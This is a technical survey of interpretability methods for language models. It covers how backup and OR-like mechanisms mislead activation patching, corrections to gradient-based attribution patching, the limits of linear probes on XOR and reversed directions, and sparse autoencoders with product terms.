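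Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a toy transformer with two heads that each output 1. If x is the sum of the heads' outputs, max(0, x − 1) behaves as an AND and 1 − max(0, 1 − x) as an OR. With both heads on, x is 2, where the OR is completely flat, so a gradient there is zero for both heads. (Gradient-based scores have other errors, which the next section covers.)

Chen and colleagues fix this by running each search in both directions. For ACDC, they keep an edge if the sum of its noising and denoising effects exceeds the threshold. They can also label the edges by comparing the noising and denoising circuits. Edges found only by noising are AND edges, those found only by denoising are OR edges, and those found by both are ADDER edges. If one circuit is much larger than the other, its surplus ADDER edges get the wrong label, so they use circuits with equal numbers of edges. This gave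 acceptable results in a test on IOI but remains an assumption elsewhere.

They tested the combined method on GPT-2 small with three tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, and the difference was largest for linear estimation. This is a looser test of completeness than Wang and colleagues', because removing a single edge is enough to break an AND. Combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For IOI circuits of 5,000 edges, two runs had on average about 510 fewer differences with EdgePruning, 127 fewer with ACDC and 15 fewer with EAP.

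Faithfulness hardly changed, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to show that their circuits are better. The result follows from their theory, because faithfulness requires only one edge per OR. The exception was linear estimation, where noising alone finds no OR edges and the combined circuits were clearly more faithful. Whether to search in both directions therefore depends on what the circuit is for. A researcher who plans to disable a behaviour needs to know all the routes, but a small working copy doesn't require them. Knowing the routes can also help with fine-tuning. In *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a logical description of each circuit keeps spare routes from counting as conflicts between two tasks.

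Finding different circuits in different runs is not good evidence of different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), ACDC produced 75 circuits for the same copying task in five models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits worked about equally well on common and rare words, although they looked specialised for one or the other. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The study also shows that a faithfulness test can be very lenient. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, rather than only the selected connections, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

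### Where the gate picture breaks down

Some of the IOI measurements fit the gates well. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each S-Inhibition head with each of the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads that feed into it. All 36 pair interactions were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, as expected for an AND gate.

The results for the backups are less consistent. The four that resemble name movers all have a negative INT, which suggests that they duplicate something. But for three of them, the pair interaction with the name movers is at most 0.02 in size, so their effect is about the same with or without the name movers. Other backups have a small INT but change a lot when the name movers are removed. L10H2 has an INT of −0.07, and its effect grows from +0.05 to +0.31. L11H2 has an INT of almost exactly zero, and it goes from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it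 by 0.24.

A dormant backup would behave similarly. Suppose B writes 1 only when A fails to, and both write 0 on the corrupted prompt. In the clean run, A writes 1 and B writes 0. Noising A does nothing because B takes over, while denoising A restores the output, so A has an INT of −1. B's activation is 0 in both runs, so patching it changes nothing in either direction. The pair interaction is still +1, as in an ordinary OR, but the two scores only reveal that A has a backup, not that the backup is B. To find B, a researcher has to ablate A and measure the other components again, as Gong and colleagues do systematically.

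Heads with opposite relationships can also have the same INT sign. Induction heads and negative name movers both have a positive INT, but their pair interactions with S-Inhibition heads are negative for induction heads and positive for negative name movers. The negative name movers aren't backups either. Without L8H6, the harm done by L10H7 falls from 1.25 to 0.62, because that harm depends on the S-Inhibition heads.

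The same component can back up one block and depend on another. On the greater-than task, ablating MLP1 (the feed-forward block in layer 1) lowers the score by 0.374, ablating MLP2 lowers it by 0.517, and ablating both lowers it by 1.107. The pair interaction is +0.216, so the two blocks partly back each other up. MLP2's interaction with MLP0 is −0.391, so MLP2 also depends on that earlier block.

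Larger groups can behave in ways that no combination of positive AND, OR and ADDER gates can, because a network built from those gates never improves when it loses more parts. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit contribute 1.44 when the circuit is intact and push towards the wrong name when it is gone. An XOR can also improve when it loses another part, and the edge labels would misclassify it. Both of its edges have large effects in both directions, so comparing the two circuits would label them ADDER edges, although an XOR has the strongest interaction of any two-part mechanism in this section.

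A researcher cannot tell from a negative pair interaction alone where the dependence arises. If A feeds B and B alone feeds the output, ablating either destroys the output and the pair interaction is −1. It is also −1 if a later component requires both A and B. To separate the two cases, a researcher can ablate A while holding B at its clean value. The output then survives in the first case and the interaction drops to zero, but in the second case the interaction stays at −1.

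*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) applies this kind of control to the IOI circuit. Ordinary patching of an S-Inhibition head lets the name movers recompute their outputs, so it never produces a run in which the S-Inhibition head changes and a name mover stays fixed. Kadu and colleagues set the outputs of both and measured how much the name mover's effect depended on the S-Inhibition head. In the median run, the effect varied by 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small interactions, but a planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of those heads' interactions were too close to numerical noise. Kadu and colleagues describe the result as exploratory.

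So once the outputs of the two groups are fixed, they combine almost additively. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' account, in which S-Inhibition heads act by changing which tokens the name movers attend to, but Kadu and colleagues did not test that mechanism.

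## Checking gradient-based attribution patching

Activation patching takes a separate run for each component, which is practical for 144 attention heads but not for individual neurons. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each one, with only two forward passes and one backward pass in total. However, these estimates can be wrong, and even correct estimates for every component can miss how the components combine.

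### Own-path error and interaction

Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect from the gradient, which is the slope of the output at the starting activation. If that slope changes between the starting activation and the patched one, the estimate is wrong even when no other component matters. Exact activation patching removes this own-path error, but interaction effects remain because they arise when several components change together.

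For any group of components, the two add up:

joint effect − sum of estimates = (sum of exact single effects − sum of estimates) + (joint effect − sum of exact single effects)

The first bracket is the own-path error and the second is the interaction. A researcher can measure both by patching each member of the group exactly and then patching the whole group at once. (An effect here is a change in output, so a drop is negative, and for two components the second bracket is minus the pair interaction.)

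An attention head that divides its attention between two positions can show own-path error alone. The weight on one position is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is that position's attention score minus the other's. If a patch moves x from 6 to −6, the weight falls by 0.995. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.030. Kramár and colleagues found that many of the important components that attribution patching missed seemed to involve flat regions like this. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

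The output of an OR is y = a + b − ab, where a is 1 when A is present and 0 when it is absent, and b does the same for B. When both are present, the slope with respect to a is 1 − b = 0, which correctly gives the effect of removing A alone. The same holds for B. Removing both lowers y from 1 to 0, and that whole effect is interaction.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use second derivatives to correct the own-path error. Let a now be a component's activation, δ the change that the patch makes to it, and M(a) the output with everything else about the input fixed. The exact effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). Their method works as follows:

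1. Run attribution patching, which gives the first-order estimate ∇M · δ.
2. Compute the second-order term ½ δᵀHδ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to this component's activation. Differentiating ∇M · δ once more gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ without building the whole matrix.
3. Divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. The result, |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|), is the reliability score. Despite the name, a high score means that the estimate is unreliable.
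4. If the score is above a threshold such as 0.3, add the second-order term to the estimate.
5. If the patch is large, split it into K equal sub-steps, make a corrected estimate for each from its own starting point, and add them up. The bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

For the attention weight above, the reliability score is about 6, which correctly flags the estimate as unreliable. One correction increases the predicted fall from 0.030 to 0.206, which is still far too small. Using five sub-steps gives 0.991.

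Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from the network downstream, and that the curvature of a component's own activation function hardly predicts it. Even so, the correction doesn't cover interactions with later components, because H contains second derivatives with respect to only one component's activation. Later components respond to the patch but aren't patched themselves.

The tests of the method covered fourteen model–task pairs, using models from five families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), greater-than and completing factual statements. The table gives the mean absolute error for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. It also includes integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over points between the original and patched activations.

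| Task and model | Attribution patching | One correction | Five sub-steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| IOI, Pythia-410M | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | too expensive |
| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |

A single correction reduced the error in thirteen of the fourteen pairs. The exception was Pythia-410M on IOI, where the patches are so large that the curvature at the start of the path predicts the rest poorly, and the correction overshoots. Anyone using the one-step version should therefore check a few components against exact patches.

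The factual tasks are harder to explain. Integrated gradients applied to one component at a time should converge to the exact effect as the number of steps increases, but with ten steps the error was still about 41% on Gemma-2-2B. Either ten steps are too few for these prompts or something other than smooth curvature contributes to the error.

Own-path error can change which heads a circuit includes. Head L4H11, an early head in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, has an exact effect of 0.765, the 7th largest of the 144 heads. Its gradient estimate is 0.174, which ranks it 27th, so a circuit of the top 26 heads would leave it out. One correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold.

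The score also produces many false alarms. In a test on 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40%. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

### Using exact patches instead

Patching a shortlisted component exactly is often faster than correcting its estimate. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because they ran the patches in batches. In Gemma-2-9B, correcting 256 neurons with five sub-steps took about 169 seconds per layer, while exact patching of all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task.

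Kramár and colleagues recommend exactly patching the components with the largest estimated effects, largest first. This removes false positives but not false negatives, so they also patch random subsets of the remaining components to bound any effect they have missed. The bound assumes that effects are additive. If A and B feed an OR and each subset includes a given component with probability p, patching A matters only when B is also patched. The test therefore gives A an effect of size p, although patching A alone has no effect, and this bias is useful for finding backups.

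Zhang and colleagues also use exact patches to correct the estimates they don't check. Their method, Guided-AP, makes 256 exact patches per layer on each prompt. It uses 64 on a sample that covers both small and large estimates, adds the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate, and uses the other 192 on the largest estimates. This works when errors on the same prompt mostly have the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, the remaining error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time only to check the largest estimates.

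Reusing corrections on new prompts is riskier. Corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion but raised it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. Guided-AP addresses only own-path error, because all its exact measurements are single patches. Zhang and colleagues note that accurate single effects don't guarantee that a circuit is faithful when its components change together.

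### Why these corrections miss an OR

The derivatives of y = a + b − ab show why correcting single estimates cannot reveal an OR from the clean run.

| | Noising, from a = b = 1 | Denoising, from a = b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for either part | 0 | 1 |
| Own second derivative | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed second derivative | −1 | −1 |
| Corrected estimate for either part | 0 | 1 |
| Exact effect of patching either part | 0 | 1 |
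| Exact effect of patching both | −1 | 1 |

In the clean run, the gradient and second derivative with respect to A alone are both zero, and the same is true for B, so the correction adds nothing. The reliability score is therefore zero divided by zero. Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite whenever the first-order estimate is zero, which flags A and B but also every component that has no effect. Only the mixed derivative, which measures how the slope for A changes with B, distinguishes the OR from two irrelevant components.

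In the corrupted run, the gradient is 1 for both parts. An analyst can get these estimates with one extra backward pass, since attribution patching already runs the model on both prompts. Comparing the two directions then approximates the last section's check with less compute, but a difference no longer implies interaction. If the output is a² and a falls from 1 to 0, the estimated drop is 2 using the clean gradient, and the estimated gain from restoring a is 0 using the corrupted gradient. The exact effect has size 1 in both directions, and the difference can't come from interaction because there is only one component. Large differences therefore need confirming with exact patches.

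Zhang and Wang acknowledge that patching components jointly adds mixed terms, which their correction leaves out. They estimate that measuring these terms would take on the order of n² Hessian-vector products for n components. In principle n should be enough, since one product in a component's direction contains that component's mixed derivatives with all the others.

They also describe a faster way to compute the correction, which can bring mixed terms in by accident. It takes one Hessian-vector product for all the components at once and reads off each component's part. For component i, that part is

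½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, summed over every other component j.

For the OR in the clean run, this gives A and B −0.5 each. The sum is the correct joint effect, but neither value correctly estimates the effect of patching that component alone. To judge a "second-order" attribution, a reader needs to know whether the code computed the components separately or together.

The mixed terms can be much larger than the own-path term. Zhang and colleagues compared them for heads in Qwen3-8B on IOI, combining each head's mixed derivatives as the square root of their summed squares. The median ratio of this total to the head's own second derivative was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77.2 among all 1,152. Most of the increase comes from having more partners. Per partner, the mixed derivative is typically about one to two times the head's own. These figures describe curvature at the clean starting point, so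 they don't establish how large the interactions would be after full patches.

### Methods that change the path or the gradient

Integrated gradients corrects different errors depending on how it moves the components. Moving one component while the others stay at their clean values corrects own-path error, but it still gives zero for each part of the OR. This also takes a lot of compute. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten steps for every head of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

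Moving all the components together takes far less compute, and it includes interaction. Along this path, each part of the OR scores −0.5, as does each part of an AND and each of two independent contributions of 0.5. The scores add up to the joint effect, but you can't tell from them which mechanism produced it.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which takes the same compute as attribution patching but changes the rules of the backward pass. The new rules treat the scale factor in a normalisation layer as a constant, and an activation function as multiplication by a constant. In models that multiply activations together, they also halve the gradient through each product. The method is designed to match exact single patches, so it mainly addresses own-path error. On 100 IOI prompts, the correlation with exact patching for the feed-forward outputs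 of GPT-2 Large rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The correlation rose less in Qwen2-7B, from 0.471 to 0.622, and fell slightly for attention outputs in GPT-2 Small.

The halving rule can fail to distinguish the two errors. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) gives an example in which an input of 3 is multiplied by 4 and by 5, and the two results, 12 and 15, are multiplied together. Setting the input to zero lowers the output by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360, so halving gives the right answer. If the 12 and 15 came from two separate components, however, removing either would lower the output by the full 180, and halving would credit each with only 90.

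Edin and colleagues address interactions directly. They describe an OR inside a single attention head, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to positions with values 1, 1 and 0. Ablating either of the first two positions' attention scores moves its weight to the other position, so the output stays at 1, but ablating both scores reduces the output to 0. The gradient of the output with respect to each of these scores is zero. Their method, GIM, spreads the attention weights more evenly during the backward pass so that the gradient doesn't vanish, which brings the estimates closer to the effect of ablating several scores together.

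GIM does badly when judged against exact single patching. Zhang and Wang found it less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, with an error of 54.71% on IOI in GPT-2 small. GIM does better on one of the MIB benchmark's measures, which is how much of the model's performance the selected circuits recover across a range of sizes. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, GIM scored 2.02 on IOI and 2.47 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 1.21 and 0.85 for exact patching of one connection at a time. On IOI in GPT-2 small, exact patching scored slightly higher, with 2.30 to GIM's 2.24.

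Exact patching has no own-path error, so its low scores on Qwen must have another cause, plausibly interaction. But the evidence is indirect. Scores above 1 mean that circuits outperform the full model on average, so leaving out components that hurt performance also raises the score. Edin and colleagues concede that GIM relies on the assumption that a change will affect all the interacting attention scores, which won't always be true. They argue that the joint effect is the right target if an intervention would change several attention scores at once, and the single effect if it would change only one.

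## Checking linear probes

Unlike patching, a linear probe reads a property from a network's activations without changing them. The probe classifies the property as present if a weighted sum of the activations is above a threshold. Because of this threshold, a probe can be perfectly accurate even when the property has several causes whose effects aren't additive.

### What success and failure show

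Suppose an activation encodes two features, A and B, along separate directions, and let a and b be 1 when each is present and 0 otherwise. The score a + b − 0.5 is positive whenever at least one feature is present, so a linear probe can detect an OR without error. An additive model can't fit an OR exactly, but a classifier only has to put each case on the right side of the threshold. A probe for dangerous requests could therefore classify every request correctly while merging two unrelated causes, such as questions about weapons and questions about malware, and we couldn't tell this from its accuracy.

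A linear probe cannot compute the XOR of A and B from an activation that encodes only A and B. For any score w₀ + w₁a + w₂b, the scores for "A only" and "B only" have the same total as the scores for "both" and "neither", so the first two cannot both be positive while the last two are negative, as XOR requires. When all four combinations are equally common, the best logistic regression has zero weights and is right half the time. However, a probe that detects the OR instead gets three of the four combinations right. A probe's accuracy on a balanced XOR must therefore exceed 75%, not just 50%, to be evidence that the activation contains more than A and B.

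### A rare route

Suppose a property is present whenever A or B is present. A occurs in half of all inputs and B, independently, in 1%. Out of 10,000 inputs, 5,000 contain A, 50 contain only B and 4,950 contain neither. A probe that reads only A misses all 50 inputs that contain only B, but it is still 99.5% accurate. Other overall measures are also high. The probe finds 99% of the positive cases, and its AUROC (the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half) is 0.995.

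Such a probe is easy to train by accident. The best least-squares fit is 0.005 + 0.99a + 0.5b, which gives B alone a score of 0.505, barely above a threshold of 0.5. Most probes use regularisation, which penalises large weights and shrinks the weight of a rare feature most. If we add a penalty of 0.001 times the sum of squared weights to the mean squared error, A's weight falls by 0.4% and B's by 9%. The score for B alone then drops to 0.46, so the probe misses all 50 cases.

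Collecting 100 cases of B alone would take about 20,000 random inputs. It is more efficient to write or search for inputs that contain B without A and compare them with inputs that contain neither. On that comparison, the probe that reads only A has an AUROC of 0.5.

### One direction, opposite meanings

A probe can also fail because the network encodes the same property differently across contexts. Suppose the network encodes the property along a direction u in one context and along −u in another. If the contexts are equally common, the average activation is the same whether or not the property is present, so a linear probe trained on both contexts does no better than chance. A probe trained only in the first context is 100% accurate there and 0% accurate in the second. If the second context makes up 5% of the test set, the overall accuracy is still 95%.

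This is an XOR of the context and the position along u. If the activation also encodes the context along another direction, multiplying the readings along the two directions recovers the property. Otherwise, no probe of that activation can recover it, because the same activation corresponds to opposite values of the property in the two contexts.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found reversals like this in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions, then applied it after the model had read a conversation. After one conversation, in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god, the probe still classified answers to basic science questions roughly as before, but scored false answers about chakras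 as more factual than true ones. A test set of general questions would not have revealed the problem. Steering the model along the same direction could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

The direction may have kept its meaning if the probe was tracking what the model would say in its current role, which normally coincides with the truth. Consistent with this, the model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%. Lampinen and colleagues tried to rule out a simple version of this explanation by including training examples in which the model had been told to give opposite answers. The reversal persisted. They still favour a role-playing explanation but haven't established the mechanism.

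### Do language models encode XORs?

A linear probe can detect an XOR if the network has already computed it and stored it along a separate direction. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a LessWrong post, tested this on Llama-2-13B with statements about cities. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained "not". The XOR of these two features had no obvious use to the model, yet linear probes detected it almost perfectly, as they did for every other pair Marks tried. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still read the individual features, but the XOR probe's accuracy no longer exceeded 75%.

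Some replies report weaker results. One researcher ran a similar test on another model and got over 90% accuracy for each feature but at most 75% for their XOR, which a probe for the OR could match. Others found that in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, the XOR probe beat 75% only in the last layer at one point in training. XOR directions therefore seem common in at least one model, but they aren't universal.

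One plausible explanation is interference. If the same attention heads carry A and B, the model may write A slightly differently when B is present. This adds a small term proportional to ab to the activation. The XOR equals a + b − 2ab, so a probe can then read the XOR linearly. *Compressed Computation* (2025) supports part of this account with a toy model in which both a basic feature and an XOR are linearly readable. Reading the XOR requires a weight vector with about 2.4 times the norm, so a regularised probe will usually favour the basic feature.

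XOR directions can also degrade a probe for A alone. If B is absent from the training data, A and the XOR always agree, so the probe gives weight to both directions. When B is present, the XOR is the opposite of A. If the XOR signal is as strong as A's, the two cancel and the probe does no better than chance. If it is half as strong, the probe's margin falls by 40%, from 1.25 to 0.75 in units of A's contribution, which may still be enough. Marks found that a probe for true statements transferred well from "Alice" to "Bob" but less well from plain statements to negated ones. Training data should therefore vary in features that seem irrelevant to the property.

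### Features with more than one dimension

Some features need several dimensions. Language models can arrange the days of the week or the months in a circle, and moving an activation around the circle changes the model's answers to calendar questions in predictable ways. A linear probe can pick out any single month, because a straight line can cut one point off a circle. Twelve successful probes would therefore suggest twelve separate directions, when the months all lie in one plane. A linear probe can also detect a run of neighbouring months, such as a season, but it can't separate odd months from even ones. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) shows that separating 2N points with alternating labels on a circle requires a polynomial of degree N, which is 6 for the months.

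Linear probes can hide shared structure even when they are almost perfectly accurate. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) examines a model trained on a board game with 64 squares, each in one of three states. Linear probes use 192 separate directions and reach 99% accuracy. A probe that builds each direction by combining a vector for the square with a vector for its state does equally well with 57.5% as many parameters.

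### What product terms add

A quadratic probe adds products of activations to the weighted sum, and a polynomial probe can also include higher-degree terms. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) start with a linear probe, freeze it, and then train terms of degree two to five, one degree at a time. They limit the number of parameters by using powers of only 64 weighted sums for each degree. Lee and Kondor mostly use a single product of two weighted sums, plus linear terms.

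The table compares these probes with linear ones. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

| Task and model | Measure | Linear | With products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced XOR, artificial data | Balanced accuracy | 50.1% | 100% |
| Subject–verb agreement, Pythia-410M | AUROC | 0.755 | 0.955 |
| Harmful compliance or needless refusal | AUROC | 0.906 | 0.976 |
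| Singular or plural, Pythia-70M | Balanced accuracy | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| Harmful prompts, Gemma 3 27B | F1 | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Harmful prompts, Qwen3-30B | F1 | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Harmful prompts, gpt-oss-20b | F1 | 86.7% | 88.1% |
| Harmful prompts, Llama 3.2 3B | F1 | 83.2% | 84.5% |

The large gains come from properties that are XORs by construction. A subject and verb agree if both are singular or both are plural, and the property in the third row is whether a model answered a risky prompt or refused a safe one. The linear probe's 0.906 on that row is surprisingly high for an XOR, perhaps because the four combinations of risky or safe and answered or refused weren't equally common.

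Oldfield and colleagues found gains of at most 1.4 percentage points for harmful prompts in general, although accuracy on some categories of harm rose by up to 10%. On Qwen3-30B the polynomial gained 1.85 points on validation data drawn from the training set, but only 0.04 on the separate test set. The gain was larger when they applied the Gemma probes to ToxicChat, a dataset with different standards for what counts as harmful. F1 rose from 46.3% to 57.7%, and false alarms on harmless prompts fell from 12.5% to 8.0%.

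More product terms can make a probe worse. For subject–verb agreement, Lee and Kondor first trained 30 linear probes for grammatical features and applied them to both words, then combined the 60 scores. Including every pairwise product gave an AUROC of 0.872 on Pythia-410M, well below the 0.955 from a single product, because the larger probe overfitted. In a related test, multiplying just the scores for singular and plural gave 86.3% balanced accuracy, compared with 73.0% for products of raw activations. It therefore helps to score known features first and multiply those scores. (*PolySAE* (2026) adds product terms to sparse dictionaries, the subject of the next section.)

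If a probe succeeds with a product term, both features are readable, but the probe may be doing the multiplication itself. To check whether the network has already computed an XOR, a researcher can train a linear probe on the full activation and compare it with a linear probe on the two feature scores alone. Lee and Kondor report that an XOR needs degree two at every layer they tested in two Pythia models. But they had reduced each activation to three feature scores beforehand, so they couldn't have detected a separate XOR direction like the ones Marks found.

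### Running the checks

These checks cover the cases above:

1. List the known causes of the property and the contexts in which it occurs. Collect test inputs for every combination, including each cause without the others, and report accuracy for each combination separately. This is the only step here that exposes an OR, because a linear probe already fits an OR perfectly and product terms can't improve on it.
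2. Train a probe for each cause. Fit one classifier to their scores and another to the scores plus their products, then compare the two on held-out data.
3. Group the inputs by context, or cluster them without using the labels, and fit a probe in each group. Test every probe on the other groups. Accuracy well below 50% suggests that a direction has reversed. Random groups of the same sizes show how much of any difference comes from having less training data. (A later section covers fuller tests for mixtures.)
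4. Keep related inputs on the same side of the split between training and test data. Marks's first experiments split small, balanced sets of statements at random, so a country with more true statements in training had more false ones in testing. This probably explains why some of the probes scored below 50%.
5. Repeat the comparison on control tasks, as described below.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. These tasks replace the real labels with random ones, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If adding product terms raises both accuracies equally, the terms have only made the probe better at memorising. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compares linear probes with small neural networks on word forms and dictionary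 forms in six languages. The networks were rarely more selective, except in Turkish.

With 48 prompts and 4,096 activation values per prompt, a linear probe can fit almost any labels perfectly. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) uses a dataset of this size to train probes that separate politically sensitive prompts from ordinary ones. For comparison, it also trains "null probes" on unrelated pairs of topics, such as food and technology.

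A classifier that uses only the words of the prompt is another useful control. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests clearly beat such a classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of this advantage disappeared on an independent set, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

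### Why decoding does not show use

A probe can read information that the network never uses, or uses only at another position. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines chat models that became less likely to refuse harmful requests after training on harmless data. At the end of the user's request, probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones as well as they had before that training. At the last token of the chat template, the original probe kept only 0.38 of its separation, and a retrained one kept 0.67. Probing only the request would not have revealed that the models had become less safe.

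To show that a network uses a property, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes, as *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) recommends. Backups can hide the effect here too, so testing both noising and denoising is worthwhile. If a probe needs a product of two features, the probe alone cannot show whether their effects on the output are additive, but the researcher can check this by measuring the pair interaction between their directions.

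## Checking sparse dictionaries

Unlike a linear probe, a sparse dictionary needs no labels. It learns thousands of directions at once, and researchers name them afterwards from the texts on which they are active. In the usual kind, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an encoder computes a strength for each feature and sets all but a few to zero. A decoder then adds up the directions of the active features:

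x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of an activation x, b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is its strength. A feature contributes along the same direction whatever else is active.

### A product in an additive decoder

Suppose a layer's activation is Au + Bv + ABw, where A and B are 1 when two features are present and 0 otherwise. The vector w is added only when both are present, which could happen if the network represents "Starbucks" as more than "star" plus "coffee". The decoder has no product term, so training can end in one of three ways.

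**The dictionary leaves out w.** Let A and B occur independently on 1% of inputs each, and let u, v and w be orthogonal unit vectors. Au and Bv each have variance 0.0099, and ABw has variance 0.0001, so a dictionary with only u and v explains about 99.5% of the total variance. On the 1 in 10,000 inputs that contain both features, it misses a third of the activation's squared length. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary covers interactions.

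**The conjunction of A and B gets its own feature**, with direction u + v + w, and the features for A and B switch off when it is active. A linear encoder can do this because w·x is 1 only when both are present, while (u − w)·x is 1 for A alone and 0 for both together. The reconstruction is perfect, and when both are present it needs one active feature instead of the three that separate directions for u, v and w would need, so a penalty on active features favours it. But the feature labelled "A" is then inactive on inputs that contain both A and B.

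**The directions of the features for A and B shift towards w**, becoming u + cw and v + cw. If both features always have strength 1 when present, the error is smallest when c is about 0.01 in the example above, which is negligible. This value of c rises to 1/3 if half of A's occurrences coincide with B and half of B's with A.

### Splitting, absorption and leftover error

In absorption, a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's inputs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. In feature splitting, several narrow features replace a general one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature active on all of them.

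Neither problem is evidence of interaction by itself. New York is always a US city, so a New York feature can include the general US-city direction, which leaves one fewer feature active, even if the network only adds. The usual test, which *Tree SAE* (2026) describes, uses the first letters of words. It selects the dictionary features that best detect a letter and measures absorption by counting the words they miss. If adding another feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, the letter counts as split. The test finds cases that a feature misses but doesn't explain why it misses them.

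Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that the features are right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. On real language-model activations, random baselines with frozen parameters did as well as trained SAEs on reconstruction, interpretability, probing and causal editing.

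*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the dictionary's leftover error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a nonlinear remainder, which looks less like features that the dictionary has yet to learn. A missing ABw would fall in the linear part because, although it is a product of A and B, it is also the activation's component along w.

### Adding products to the decoder

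*PolySAE* keeps the linear encoder and adds pair and triple terms to the decoder. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 values, so a separate direction for every pair would require about 103 billion parameters. PolySAE instead forms a small number of weighted sums of the feature strengths, squares and cubes them, and maps the results back to the activation. For two feature strengths z₁ and z₂, squaring z₁ + z₂ produces 2z₁z₂, so every pair gets a term, but all pairs share 64 directions. This adds about 2.5–3% to the parameters of the GPT-2 dictionary.

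The experiments covered four models with up to 2 billion parameters and three ways of enforcing sparsity. Adding product terms did not improve reconstruction overall. The error rose in seven of the twelve comparisons, fell in three and was unchanged in two. The activations may still contain products, since a gain of half a percentage point, as in the example above, would be hard to detect.

The gains came in probing. F1 rose by an average of 8.3 points across six tasks when the classifier used a single feature, although the gain on Gemma-2-2B was only 0.7 to 4.7 points. With five features, the average gain fell to about 5.5 points. The classifiers take the feature strengths as input, not the products, so the product terms help indirectly, perhaps by absorbing variation between contexts that would otherwise split a feature.

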